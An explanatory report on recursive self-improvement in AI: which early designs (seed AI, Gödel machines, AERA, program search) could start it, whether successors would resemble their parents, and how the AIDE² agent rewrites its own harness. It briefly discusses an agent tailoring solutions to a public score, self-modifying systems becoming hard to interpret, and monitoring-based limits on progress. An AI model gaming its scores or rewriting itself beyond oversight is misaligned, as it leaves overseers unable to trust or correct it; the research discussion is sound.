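# Which AI architectures could start recursive self-improvement, and would their successors resemble them?

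## What is recursive self-improvement, and when do two AI systems count as alike?

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system helps build a better AI system, which is then better at building the next one. Parts of the loop already exist in industry. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) presents a model for writing software as the company's first that was "instrumental in creating itself". The team used early versions to find bugs in the model's training run, manage its deployment and diagnose its test results. GPT‑5.3‑Codex is a large language model (LLM), a neural network that developers train first to predict large amounts of text and other data, then to follow instructions and complete tasks.

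Here the helper and the result were the same sort of machine. Suppose a later model does far more of the work, including choosing its replacement's design and running the training. The replacement might be a larger or better-trained language model, or it might work on a principle that no LLM uses. In the second case, much of what people have learned about LLMs would not apply to it. Which kinds of AI could start such a loop is therefore a separate question from whether their successors would resemble them.

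Both questions go back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. The result would be an "intelligence explosion", a phrase from Good's paper that Salvaggio (2026) quotes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Good (1965) was more guarded about resemblance in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He thought the first such machine would most likely contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", a guess that has held up well so far. But machines would design its descendants, and Good declined to guess "what principles they will devise".

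### What makes improvement recursive

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on the path from human-level AI to superintelligence, uses the "self" in recursive self-improvement in a purely structural sense, to mean that AI improves the process that produces AI. The word causes some confusion because it suggests a single program editing its own source code, whereas the process can run through a whole company. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing infrastructure, provided that the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. Having AI do a growing share of research work does not by itself meet this condition.

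Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for the stronger case of an AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. ("Successor" here means whatever a round of improvement produces, whether an edited version of the old system or one that developers trained from scratch.) Nobody has built such an AI yet. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), models at the company by September 2026 carried out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities and judged the results.

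Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, put the recursive part into a formula. They write one round of improvement as

X(k+1) = I(k)[ X(k) ; Φ(k) ]

where k counts the rounds, X is the part under revision, Φ is the feedback, and I is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and applies changes. If I stays fixed, X may get better at its tasks round after round and never get any better at improving. Recursion in the full sense needs I to gain as well. Roman Yampolskiy drew much the same line in 2015, in a three-level scheme that *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out. Level 1 is mere self-modification, as in a computer virus that rewrites itself without getting better at anything. Level 2, weak recursive self-improvement, raises performance inside a fixed algorithmic framework and runs into diminishing returns. At level 3 the ability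 to improve itself improves, and no system in use has convincingly got there.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and found that nearly all study an even more modest form of self-improvement, "bounded self-refinement", in which a system improves against a fixed outside test. In open-ended self-improvement, the system would also revise the test or the process it uses to improve.

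These schemes grade the improvement loop but don't measure how much a successor resembles its parent. An LLM that trained another ordinary LLM into a better AI researcher could reach level 3 without a new design. Neural architecture search, in which a program tries many network layouts and keeps the best, does change the design, but it counts as level 2 because the search program stays the same.

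### How developers build a frontier system

To judge whether two AI systems are alike, we must specify which parts to compare. Today's most capable systems, called frontier systems, have several layers.

Chips are the bottom layer. OpenAI designed GPT-5.3-Codex for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system, and trained and served it on that hardware. AI can also help design chips, but Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that hardware gains usually require years of manufacturing and construction. Software gains can feed back into research almost immediately.

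The design of the network comes next, and is what "architecture" means in the strict sense. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers, called weights, and the design sets which numbers combine with which. Anthropic reports that all current frontier models use the Transformer, a design from 2017. A Transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a list of numbers. In its central step, called attention, it compares each token with the ones before it, turns the comparisons into shares that add up to one, and uses those shares to blend information from the other tokens into that token's list. Doubling the length of a text therefore roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Many models also use a mixture of experts, in which part of a layer is split into many sub-networks and a small router sends each token to only a few of them.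 This means a model can have a trillion weights without using them all on every token.

The weights start out random, and pre-training gives them useful values. The network processes an enormous body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Gradient descent computes the direction in which a tiny change to each weight would lower the loss, makes that change, and repeats this with the next batch of text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, treats the loss as a measure of how well the raw model compresses text and as a useful forecast of its strength at that stage.

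The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task, such as a coding problem with a test attached, and a program checks the answer. Training then makes the kind of text that led to success more likely. According to Kaplan, this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants, and none of these gains show up in the pre-training loss. Genewein and colleagues observe that such later training has begun to use as much compute as pre-training, or more. Once it ends, the weights are fixed. The present learning method is text prediction by gradient descent, followed by RL. Together with the Transformer, it forms the present paradigm, the combination of network design and learning method that most of the field shares and builds on.

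The harness around the frozen model consists of instructions, tools, memory, and ordinary code that runs the model in a loop so that it can act, look at the result and act again. Chen and colleagues count a model as an agent only when it runs inside such a loop. Both people and the model can read and edit the harness, so a model editing its own harness is the most concrete form of an AI that rewrites itself.

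A self-improving system could in principle change any of these layers, but some changes take much longer than others. New harness code can run within minutes, while a large training run can take three months or more, by Chan and colleagues' figures. A new network design usually means pre-training from scratch, because weights trained for one design can rarely be reused in full in another. Some improvements don't change the design at all. Genewein and colleagues distinguish a "genetic" route, through better code and blueprints, from a "memetic" one, in which a model produces proofs, tools or worked solutions and its successor learns from them. They add a cooperative route, in which groups of agents gain by specialising and put the resources they save into further growth.

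### Four degrees of change

No standard scale exists for comparing successors with their predecessors, so this report uses its own, given below. It sorts successors by how deep the change goes, and leaves out chips because a new chip can run an old model.

1. New harness, same model. OpenAI's engineers used Codex to adapt the harness for GPT-5.3-Codex, for instance. An edit of this sort leaves every weight as it was, and anyone with the old code can undo it.
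2. Same network design, retrained or retuned. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on a general capability index, according to the summary of Kaplan's figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). That pattern fits a similar foundation with better training on top, though equal losses cannot prove that the networks were identical.
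3. New network design, same learning method. A developer might replace most of a Transformer's attention layers with state-space layers, such as those of the designs S4 and Mamba, and keep a few attention layers to make a hybrid. A state-space layer carries a running summary h of fixed size and updates it with each token x, in the simplest form as h(new) = A·h(old) + B·x, where training sets A and B. The work then grows in proportion to the length of the text and not with its square. The hybrid still learns by predicting text.
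4. New learning method. The example has to be hypothetical: a general learner that needs no text pre-training and picks up what it knows by acting in the world or in simulations.

The boundaries between these degrees are not sharp. A mixture of experts changes the network, but the result is still a Transformer and most of the know-how carries over, so it falls somewhere between degrees 2 and 3. The growth of RL similarly blurs the boundary between degrees 3 and 4. If developers spend ever more on RL and less on pre-training, the learning method will at some point have changed, but no single release will mark the change. People in this debate also often use "architecture" to include the learning method, so two of them can disagree about a "new architecture" while expecting the same system.

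Genewein and colleagues draw the line in a different place. They discuss Mamba and S4 as possible "evolutions" of the current paradigm and reserve "paradigm shift" for completely novel architectures or ways of training. One of their guesses for such a shift is RL-based pre-training. As their treatment of Mamba shows, a change of degree 3 can be unremarkable. Here, an architectural discontinuity means a change of degree 3 or 4 large enough that knowledge of the old systems is a poor guide to the new ones. Two systems count as alike when that knowledge still carries over. Likeness also depends on which two systems are compared. Each successor in a fast loop might differ only a little from its parent, and the fiftieth might still have very little in common with the first.

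### Design and capability change separately

None of this measures how good a system is. oaoage reports about the same pre-training loss, 0.904, for OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o1, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the capability index and o1 scored 142.5. A third OpenAI model, o3, scored 149 with a loss of 0.902, while GPT-4.5 scored only 137 despite a clearly lower loss of 0.876. Better text prediction cannot explain that ordering. The most likely explanation is more and better RL on a familiar kind of network, which is a degree 2 change with a large effect. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also fits this explanation. It dates a 90% acceleration in the best scores on Epoch's own capability index to April 2024, around when reasoning models and heavier use of RL arrived. DeepMind's AlphaZero is an older and clearer example. It reached superhuman play in chess, shogi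 and Go by learning from its own games, while its design stayed fixed.

A new design can also arrive without a large jump in performance. Before the Transformer, language researchers relied on the LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads a text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, notes that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. At a small scale, a change of degree 3 that later reshaped the field would have looked far less impressive. Genewein and colleagues list this among the obstacles to paradigm shifts in general, because people may recognise a shift only at a scale that takes a lot of money and engineering to reach.

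An intelligence explosion could happen without a sudden change in architecture. Chan and colleagues define the explosion by its speed, as years of AI progress in months or less, and the software advances that could drive it range from cleaner data to new paradigms. Anthropic describes AI research as mostly incremental. Ideas on the order of the Transformer "arrive years apart", and in between researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. A self-improvement loop made only of these incremental steps could still run very fast.

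### Why forecasters care

Forecasts of AI progress extend trends in systems that already exist. Genewein and colleagues, for instance, multiply yearly growth in computation per dollar (1.5 times), hardware spending (2.5 times) and algorithmic efficiency (3 times). They round the product, 11.25, down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Estimating how much this growth improves ability is a separate step that also relies on past models. A successor with a different learning method might need far less computation for the same ability, or might improve much more with each increase in computation. The same researchers call forecasts beyond a paradigm shift "quite vacuous".

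Safety measures have the same dependence. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone. Kaplan replied that loss does not measure what RL adds, so it already misses part of the progress in today's models. Loss would fail altogether as a measure for a successor of degree 4, because a system that never trained on predicting text has no pre-training loss to limit.

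## What must a system have to start improving its own design, and which early designs had it?

The first system in a self-improving loop has to design something better than itself. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers set out what that takes by splitting I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion into premises that critics could attack separately. By then several groups had tried to build self-improving programs without language models, and their designs ran into trouble at different points.

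### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls a machine "AI" if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" if it is more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" if it is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
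3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

If all three premises hold, there will be AI++. Chalmers allows centuries for "before long" and decades for "soon after". Each premise also makes an exception for "defeaters", such as a war or a decision not to build successors, which would keep a system from using an ability it has.

Chalmers gives two reasons to expect human-level AI. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out a selection effect that weakens the evolutionary argument. Even if intelligence evolves on almost no planets, the beings who wonder about it will all live on one where it did. Partly for that reason, Chalmers gave the argument a secondary role in a reply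 to critics that shares the original paper's main title, *The Singularity*.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, since parents can't get cleverer children by reproducing better. Direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are probably extendible, because people can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm. Today's language models come from machine learning, and the growth of pre-training and reinforcement learning extends that method in Chalmers's sense.

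The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method extends without limit. Chalmers replied that a small extension is enough to get from AI to AI+, and that more intelligent systems would then keep finding new and better methods. If so, the loop would go through several methods on its way to superintelligence, and successors might not resemble their ancestors.

The last premise works by induction. It starts with a first AI+ that is more intelligent than its creator by a factor of δ. Chalmers then assumes a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The first AI+ can therefore design a system more intelligent than itself by the same factor, that system can do the same, and so on. If δ is 1.1, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5%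 to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Both sequences begin with a 10% gain, so one successful round of self-improvement is little evidence of which one is under way.

The evidence for the thesis is thin. Chalmers points out that a modest difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a very large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing much. A teacher in an audience at Berkeley responded with a parody of Good's argument: if we taught someone to surpass all existing teachers, this "superteacher" could teach even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". The thesis plausibly fails for teaching, because a teacher who is 10% better need not produce teachers who are 10% better, and the pupils' brains limit how much they can learn. Chalmers thinks AI design may differ from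 teaching in these respects, but concedes that the whole argument may depend largely on the thesis.

Chalmers's argument also works if the proportionality holds only within some class of systems, which could be a subset of architectures, as long as each member can build a better member. The loop could then run entirely within one family of designs. Chalmers also allows for "hill-leaping", in which a designer sees a promising but distant region of possible minds and moves there directly instead of improving step by step. Because the argument allows both cases, it doesn't settle whether the successors would resemble the first system.

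### Starting from a copied brain

Whole brain emulation shows why the method used to build a system matters as much as its level of intelligence. An emulation simulates a brain's internal processes in enough detail to roughly reproduce the original's behavior. Chalmers argues that brute-force simulation could produce human-level AI without much theory of how intelligence works. But once the copy is good enough, improving the emulation only makes it more faithful to the same mind, and the procedure includes no way to make that mind more intelligent.

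An emulated AI researcher could still do AI research. Chalmers suggests running emulations on faster hardware or in large clusters, and altering parts of the simulated brain to see what happens. Hall (2007) estimated in *Self-improving AI* that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software on equally expensive hardware would run 1,000 times as fast and produce a human's lifetime intellectual output in a couple of weeks. This assumes that speed doubles every year. If it doubles every two years, as in Chalmers's example, the software would run only 32 times as fast after ten years, but it would still do the work of a forty-year career in fifteen months.

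Chalmers distinguishes intelligence from speed and numbers, so emulation alone would not produce AI+ and would need to be combined with another method. If the emulated researchers found that method in machine learning, their successor would be a trained program rather than a copied brain. Chalmers also expects that biologically enhanced brains would at some point drop the biological core or design wholly new systems. Self-improvement that starts from brains is therefore the clearest case where successors would not resemble the original, since the starting method can probably produce only limited improvement.

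Nobody has emulated a human brain. In the reply, Chalmers makes a conservative guess, allowing a century to simulate cells and their connections, another for the remaining structure that affects behaviour, and a third for a body and surroundings.

### Five requirements

Humans are intelligent enough to do AI research but have never run a fast loop of self-improvement on themselves. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, observes that people have access to their own source code, DNA, but still don't understand how it produces their intelligence. Asking what else people lack gives a short list of what a system needs to start the loop.

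1. Skill at AI research. General cleverness may not be enough, because a more intelligent system need not be a better designer. On the other hand, Chalmers's argument also works for a narrower ability such as programming, provided that better programmers can build better programmers still.
2. A description of itself that it can edit. This could be source code, a file of weights or the recipe for a training run. The system also needs some idea of which edits are likely to help, and a bare list of neurons and connections gives little.
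3. A cheap and reliable test of whether an edit helped. Yampolskiy asks how one should compare two programs when one is better at chess and the other at poker. It is harder still to test for intelligence above the tester's own level.
4. Cheap copies. Copies let many researchers work at once, and they let a system try an edit without risking the only working version.
5. A way to pass on what it learned. Otherwise each generation has to rediscover what the last one knew, as children partly do.

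People have the research skill, and books and schools pass on some of what they learn. They meet the other requirements poorly, since an edit to a child's DNA would take about twenty years to test and no one can copy a trained adult. Biological evolution has no research skill, but it has an editable description, copies, inheritance and a harsh test, and it took hundreds of millions of years to produce a human. The requirements therefore trade off to some extent, because a system with little research skill can compensate with an enormous number of trials that each use few resources.

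### Seed AI

"Seed AI" is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a first program that is just capable enough to start improving itself. Humans would write the seed, which would then do the rest of the work. It would mainly need an editable description of its own design and skill at research. Yampolskiy notes that nobody knew how large or intelligent such a program would have to be, but guesses that it would need roughly human-level intelligence. If the smallest working seed is very short, a brute-force search through programs might find it.

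Yampolskiy reports that Yudkowsky described three courses a self-improvement loop could take, "fizzle", "combust" and "explode", depending on the return on each round. Pessimistically, each round might return only the logarithm of what was put in. With natural logarithms, a million units of effort would return about 14 units of improvement, reinvesting those would return about 2.6, the next round about 1, and the round after that about 0, leaving nothing to reinvest.

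No one built a seed AI, because the idea specified what the first program should be able to do but not which algorithm it should use. Yampolskiy expected that in a truly recursive system, most of the source code might change from one generation to the next. If so, a seed AI's descendants would share little with it except perhaps its goals.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a far more exact design, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how formal statements can refer to themselves.

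The machine starts with two programs that run side by side. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the starting software, what the designers know about the environment, and the goal. The goal is a utility function u, typically the reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u = E[ r(now) + r(now+1) + … + r(T) ]

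Here r is the reward at each time step, T is the end of the machine's life, and E is the expected value given what the machine knows. The search then works as follows.

1. The searcher runs small programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs line by line. Each line is an axiom, an observation of the machine's own memory, or something that follows from earlier lines by a rule of logic. The available instructions make it impossible to add an invalid line.
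2. The searcher works in phases and gives short programs the most time. Each program w starts with a probability P(w), which falls as the program gets longer. In phase i, every program with P(w) of at least 2^(−i) may run for 2^i × P(w) steps. If the language has two instructions, a ten-instruction program gets 1,024 steps in phase 20, while a twenty-instruction program gets one.
3. A proof technique can also write a candidate rewrite, a piece of code called the switchprog, and ask for a check of the last line of its proof.
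4. If that line is a "target theorem" about the candidate, and there is still time to act on it, the machine hands control to the switchprog. The new code may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

The target theorem is the condition for a self-rewrite. It states that at some time t,

u(switch at t) > u(do not switch at t)

The right-hand side includes the value of continuing the search, which might find a better rewrite later. A proof therefore shows that making this rewrite now is better than waiting for another, and Schmidhuber calls the change globally optimal in that sense. The guarantee is relative to the chosen goal, the axioms and the proof searcher that the machine started with.

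One reason useful proofs are hard to find is that the search can take so many steps. In the two-instruction language, the searcher does not start running a proof technique of 100 instructions until phase 100, by which time it may have used about 10^30 steps. At a billion billion steps a second, that would take about 40,000 years. The machine can replace its searcher with a faster one, but the slow searcher must first find a proof that justifies the replacement.

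Another problem is that the value of some improvements is hard to prove. It's easy to show that doubling the speed of a subroutine, an example Schmidhuber gives, is worth a moment's work, but the value of a new learning method depends on how it performs on data from a complicated world. Researchers trained the Transformer and earlier language networks and compared the results, without first proving that the Transformer would do better. A machine that required proof could not have adopted the Transformer unless its axioms somehow captured what makes human language predictable.

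Logic also limits which rewrites the machine can approve. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, so some good rewrites may have no proof. A related result, Löb's theorem, makes it hard for the machine to approve a successor that will also act on proofs. The natural way to approve such a successor is to show that whatever it proves is true, but a consistent system can't prove this even about itself. Schmidhuber argues that a proof of the target theorem already covers later rewrites. He is right about what such a proof would establish, but that doesn't show that the machine could find one.

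Schmidhuber acknowledged in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006) that no practical Gödel machine existed yet. The furthest reported progress is in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013), an interview with a member of Schmidhuber's group. Steunebrink had built Sleight, a programming system in which running code can inspect and change its own source code, variables and record of unfinished operations. Sleight divides a program's work into tiny blocks and allows an interruption between any two of them, so a program on an ordinary desktop computer has about 50 million chances a second to examine itself. Steunebrink considered that part of the problem solved. The group was still working on how to express the system's rules inside a program that the system runs, and Löb's theorem remained a possible obstacle. It was also unclear how existing theorem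 provers would handle proofs about running code that includes the prover itself.

The Gödel machine meets some of the requirements well, with an excellent editable description and a perfectly reliable test. But the test takes a lot of computation, and the machine's only research skill is trying short programs in order. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey co-authored by Schmidhuber, presents it as the theoretical ceiling for self-improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later system built on language models, replaces proofs with empirical tests.

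Schmidhuber says a limited rewrite is often easier to prove useful than a total one, and he expects that in many cases the machine will keep searching for proofs and only speed up some of its subroutines. If he is right, requiring proof makes successors resemble their parents, at least early on, because the most radical changes are the hardest to justify.

### AERA: growth by experience

AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, takes nearly the opposite approach. Kristinn Thórisson of Reykjavik University, Eric Nivel, Steunebrink and others developed it in an EU-funded project called HumanObs. They reasoned that people can't handcraft a complex mind and should instead build a small system that grows. Thórisson calls this "constructivist AI".

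"Autocatalytic" comes from chemistry, where it describes a set of substances that help produce one another. As Yampolskiy explains the theory, the elements of AERA's program can create each other, so the program as a whole can maintain and update itself. "Reflective" means that it can analyse and rewrite its own structure. Nivel and Thórisson insisted that a program should judge such rewrites by experiment, because they considered proofs of correctness intractable. AERA therefore relies on tests that it can carry out, and lacks the Gödel machine's certainty.

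Steunebrink told Muehlhauser in 2013 that the group had implemented a full architecture on Replicode, a programming platform developed mostly by Nivel. He said the architecture met Thórisson's conditions for stable growth but was still work in progress. Ren and colleagues summarise the theory as "bounded" recursive self-improvement, in which the system modifies itself under constraints that its designers impose. Steunebrink also thought that people might have to raise such systems as parents raise children, with long interaction, occasional school-like tests and corrections, so testing them would take a lot of human time.

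AERA has the required editable description and a workable kind of test, but it lacks skill at AI research. No one has reported a version of AERA that designed a better one. Yampolskiy discusses the group's work at some length, but he wrote in 2015 that no working example of recursively self-improving software was known. Two of AERA's builders later took up a different problem. Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) describe Holon, a system that uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together, to reason about whether a whole keeps a desired property when its parts change or combine.

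### Program search and evolution

The oldest practical approach is to generate many variants of a program and keep whatever works. In the 1970s and 1980s, Douglas Lenat's AM searched for interesting mathematical concepts using heuristics, or rules of thumb. Its successor, Eurisko, stored its heuristics as code that it could modify and test, which made it one of the first programs to work on its own methods. Both systems looked promising at first and then stalled. Ren and colleagues repeat Schmidhuber's 1987 criticism that Eurisko relied heavily on its user to judge what worked, by interpreting the results and discarding unproductive heuristics.

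Genetic programming automates that step. It keeps a population of programs, scores each on a task, and makes new ones by recombining and mutating the best. Schmidhuber's 1987 version also evolved the procedures that produced the variants, so in principle the system could get better at improving programs. Hall judged that genetic programming reached the same limit as AM and Eurisko, because the number of possible programs grows so fast with their length that blind search can't reach complicated ones.

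Two later systems from Schmidhuber's laboratory made some progress by keeping better track of what had worked. The success-story algorithm let a learning program change its own learning rules, then periodically checked whether the program was getting reward faster than before. If it wasn't, the algorithm undid the recent changes. According to Schmidhuber, learners of this kind solved a complex task in a world they could only partly observe, with far more possible states than most published experiments had at the time. The test is empirical and takes fairly little computation, but it only detects whether past changes seem to have helped.

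The other system, *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (OOPS), searches for programs that solve a series of problems. It passes on what it learned by freezing the code of each program that works, so that later programs can call it or copy and edit it. Reusing earlier solutions made the search 1,000 times faster in the reported experiments, and OOPS solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 30 disks, which takes more than a billion moves. But OOPS needs problems with solutions that it can check quickly, and a change to an AI system can't be judged reliably without running the new system for a long time. For an agent with a single life, one such test could take up its whole lifetime.

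So program search had editable code that was easy to copy, usually some kind of test, and by the end a good way to pass on solutions, but it lacked research skill throughout. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the search space, which consisted of low-level code or raw network weights, and credit language models with narrowing it drastically. A model trained on a lot of code proposes edits that a programmer might try, whereas random mutation mostly produces nonsense.

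### Hall's analysis: is there a ceiling?

By 2007 many AI researchers had concluded from this record that unlimited self-improvement was impossible, and the idea that it was possible had become known as the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall asked whether the failures justified such a general conclusion. He framed the question as whether there is a level of learning ability, which he called universality, at which a program can improve itself without limit.

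Hall took two arguments against universality seriously. The first is that every animal that learns seems to hit a ceiling. Chimpanzees, for example, will never build a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they work on it. The second is that learning systems need an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some explanations over others. A strong bias speeds up learning but limits what the system can learn, and weakening it enough to make learning general also makes it hopelessly slow.

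Hall's best counterexample is science. Individual scientists forget, get set in their ways and die, but the scientific community has kept learning for centuries and has repeatedly abandoned its basic assumptions. If one researcher has the wrong bias, another may have the right one. Hall concluded that a machine that emulates such a community could improve without a fixed limit, and that the earlier programs had failed because they were below the necessary level. His claim about science is an extrapolation, because a few centuries of progress can't show that there is no upper bound. They do show that self-improvement can go far past the point where Eurisko stopped.

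Hall concluded that an AI would have to reach the level of a research scientist, for which he suggested an IQ of about 140, and that there would have to be a community of such AIs. He therefore expected a slower takeoff than others feared. He also predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was among the weakest parts of the field. But programming became one of the first professional skills at which language models excelled, so one of his reasons for expecting a slow start no longer holds.

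The requirement of a community has held up better, and it limits the advantage of being able to copy a model easily. A thousand copies of one model can do the work of a thousand workers, but they share the same training and much the same bias. If the model can't find a better learning method, its copies may all fail to find it too. To get the benefit that Hall attributes to science, a developer would need models that differ from one another, or a process that makes them try unpromising ideas.

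### Yampolskiy's obstacles

Yampolskiy's survey, eight years later, lists many more ways for a loop to stop. One is that a process runs out of things to improve. His example is a supercompiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. If someone runs it on its own code, the first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes nothing would change. The supercompiler has an editable description and a good test, and it is easy to copy, but it has a fixed set of optimization techniques, and running faster doesn't add to them.

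Another obstacle on his list is that small bugs, harmless at first, could build up over the generations until the system misjudges its successors. He also lists the possibility that the system could begin with a full understanding of its own workings and lose it as it improves, because a more complex system may be harder to understand.

Yampolskiy also offers less convincing arguments that intentional self-improvement is impossible in principle. In one, a program that can't solve a problem rewrites itself and then solves it. Since the rewriting was part of the solution, the original program could solve the problem, which contradicts the assumption that it couldn't. The same reasoning would imply that students never learn anything, because it treats whatever a system might eventually become able to do as something it can do already.

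Matt Mahoney proved that a self-improving program with no outside input adds hardly any information. The first program and the number n are enough to describe the nth program in the sequence, because running the first program for n rounds produces it. Writing down n takes only about log₂(n) bits, or about 20 bits for a million rounds. But a program can become much more able without adding much information in this sense. AlphaZero grew far stronger through the computation it did in self-play, though describing its final state takes little more than the starting program and the random numbers it used. AI research also involves experiments and outside data, and Mahoney's result doesn't limit what a system learns from them.

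### Would every loop end in the same design?

Yampolskiy suggests, in what he calls the "RSI Convergence Theory", that all systems attempting to reach superintelligence will converge on the same software architecture, so it may not matter which system starts recursive self-improvement. That architecture would be a practical variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable way the world might work, weights each possibility, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No one can build AIXI itself because it needs unlimited computing power.

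Yampolskiy argues that if intelligence has an upper limit, different systems will eventually reach it by different routes. They will then try to run faster by making their source code smaller, and so will all end up with the smallest program that has the maximum ability. He adds that systems may not converge if intelligence has no upper limit, if several equally small programs have the maximum ability, or if the systems specialise in different environments.

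Even without those exceptions, it seems wrong to infer that a system under pressure to be fast would become small. Short programs are often very slow. Hutter's bounded version of AIXI, for example, is a compact algorithm, but it considers all programs up to l bits long and runs each for up to t steps, so a single decision can take t × 2^l steps. With l at only 100 bits, that is more than 10^30 steps. Fast systems usually store a lot to avoid recomputing it, as a language model does in its weights, so pressure to be fast would give a system good reason to grow.

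The systems would also have trouble recognising the end point. No general procedure can find the shortest program for a given job, and Yampolskiy himself cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can test arbitrary programs for a property such as being very intelligent. A real system would have to stop at the best design it had found, so its starting point could permanently affect the result. For example, two Gödel machines with different axioms or proof searchers can prove different rewrites useful and stop at different designs.

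A weaker form of convergence is more plausible. Systems that face similar tasks, use similar chips and can copy each other's ideas may well settle on similar designs, just as today's frontier developers all use the Transformer. But the designs they settle on can change when the chips or tasks do.

If Yampolskiy were right that self-improving systems converge on one design, an emulated brain, a Gödel machine and a language model couldn't all resemble it. Most of them, and possibly all, would have to change beyond recognition to reach it.

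## How far have language-model systems got at improving themselves?

Language models have given program search enough of the research skill it lacked to make progress with a hundred trials. AI systems also consist largely of code, including the harness, the training scripts, the data filters and the description of the network, so a good programmer has access to most of what makes up an AI. And a program can score the results of much AI research by measuring a model's loss, its accuracy on a test set or the running time of a routine, whereas Eurisko needed its user to judge them.

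Most of the agents that edit themselves edit their harness, because it is readable text and the weights are harder to work on. A system can copy its weights but can't usefully read them, and retraining them takes far longer than editing a harness.

### How AIDE² rewrites a research agent

AIDE² is one of the more carefully tested self-improving systems. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built it at Weco AI, a company that develops research agents, and describe it in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. It has two nested loops. In the inner loop, an agent gets some code, a score to raise and a fixed budget in dollars. It edits the code, runs it, checks the score and tries again. In the outer loop, another agent works the same way to improve the inner agent's code.

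1. The outer agent reads the earlier versions of the inner agent and their grades, then rewrites the best version so far.
2. The new version works through a fixed set of tasks. Some involve training a machine-learning model, some are combinatorial puzzles of the kind set in programming contests, and some involve improving another agent's harness. On each task it sees only a public score.
3. When the money runs out, the new version submits one solution per task. AIDE² scores these solutions on private data that the new version never saw.
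4. The average private score is the new version's grade. If it beats the best grade so far, the next round starts from this version.

In symbols, the grade of agent a is

g(a) = (1/T) · [ s(1) + s(2) + … + s(T) ]

where T is the number of tasks and s(t) is the private score of the solution that a submitted for task t. The fixed budget keeps a version from winning by spending more. The private data make it hard to win by tailoring solutions to the public score.

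AIDE² ran for eight days without human help and proposed 99 rewrites. It accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, the result of two years of human work, gets 0.749 on the same tasks.

The accepted rewrites solved familiar problems in agent design. The starting agent always built on its best solution so far, so nearly all its attempts descended from a single draft. The final version divides its attempts among five strategies, from conservative edits to aggressive rewrites. It usually chooses a strategy by its past results, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried, and every five steps it continues the best solution under a different strategy. The starting agent also put its whole history into every prompt. The final version uses a short summary, and adds recurring error messages only when at least 15% of its attempts have bugs. This made the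 typical prompt between 7 and about 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark, and left more of the budget for new attempts.

One addition in the final version is a rule for rejecting solutions that scored high by luck. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule over later runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose. They say that the evolved agents are hard to interpret and may contain other leftovers from earlier rounds. Yampolskiy had worried that a self-improving system might lose its understanding of its own workings, and a small version of that problem has appeared after seven edits.

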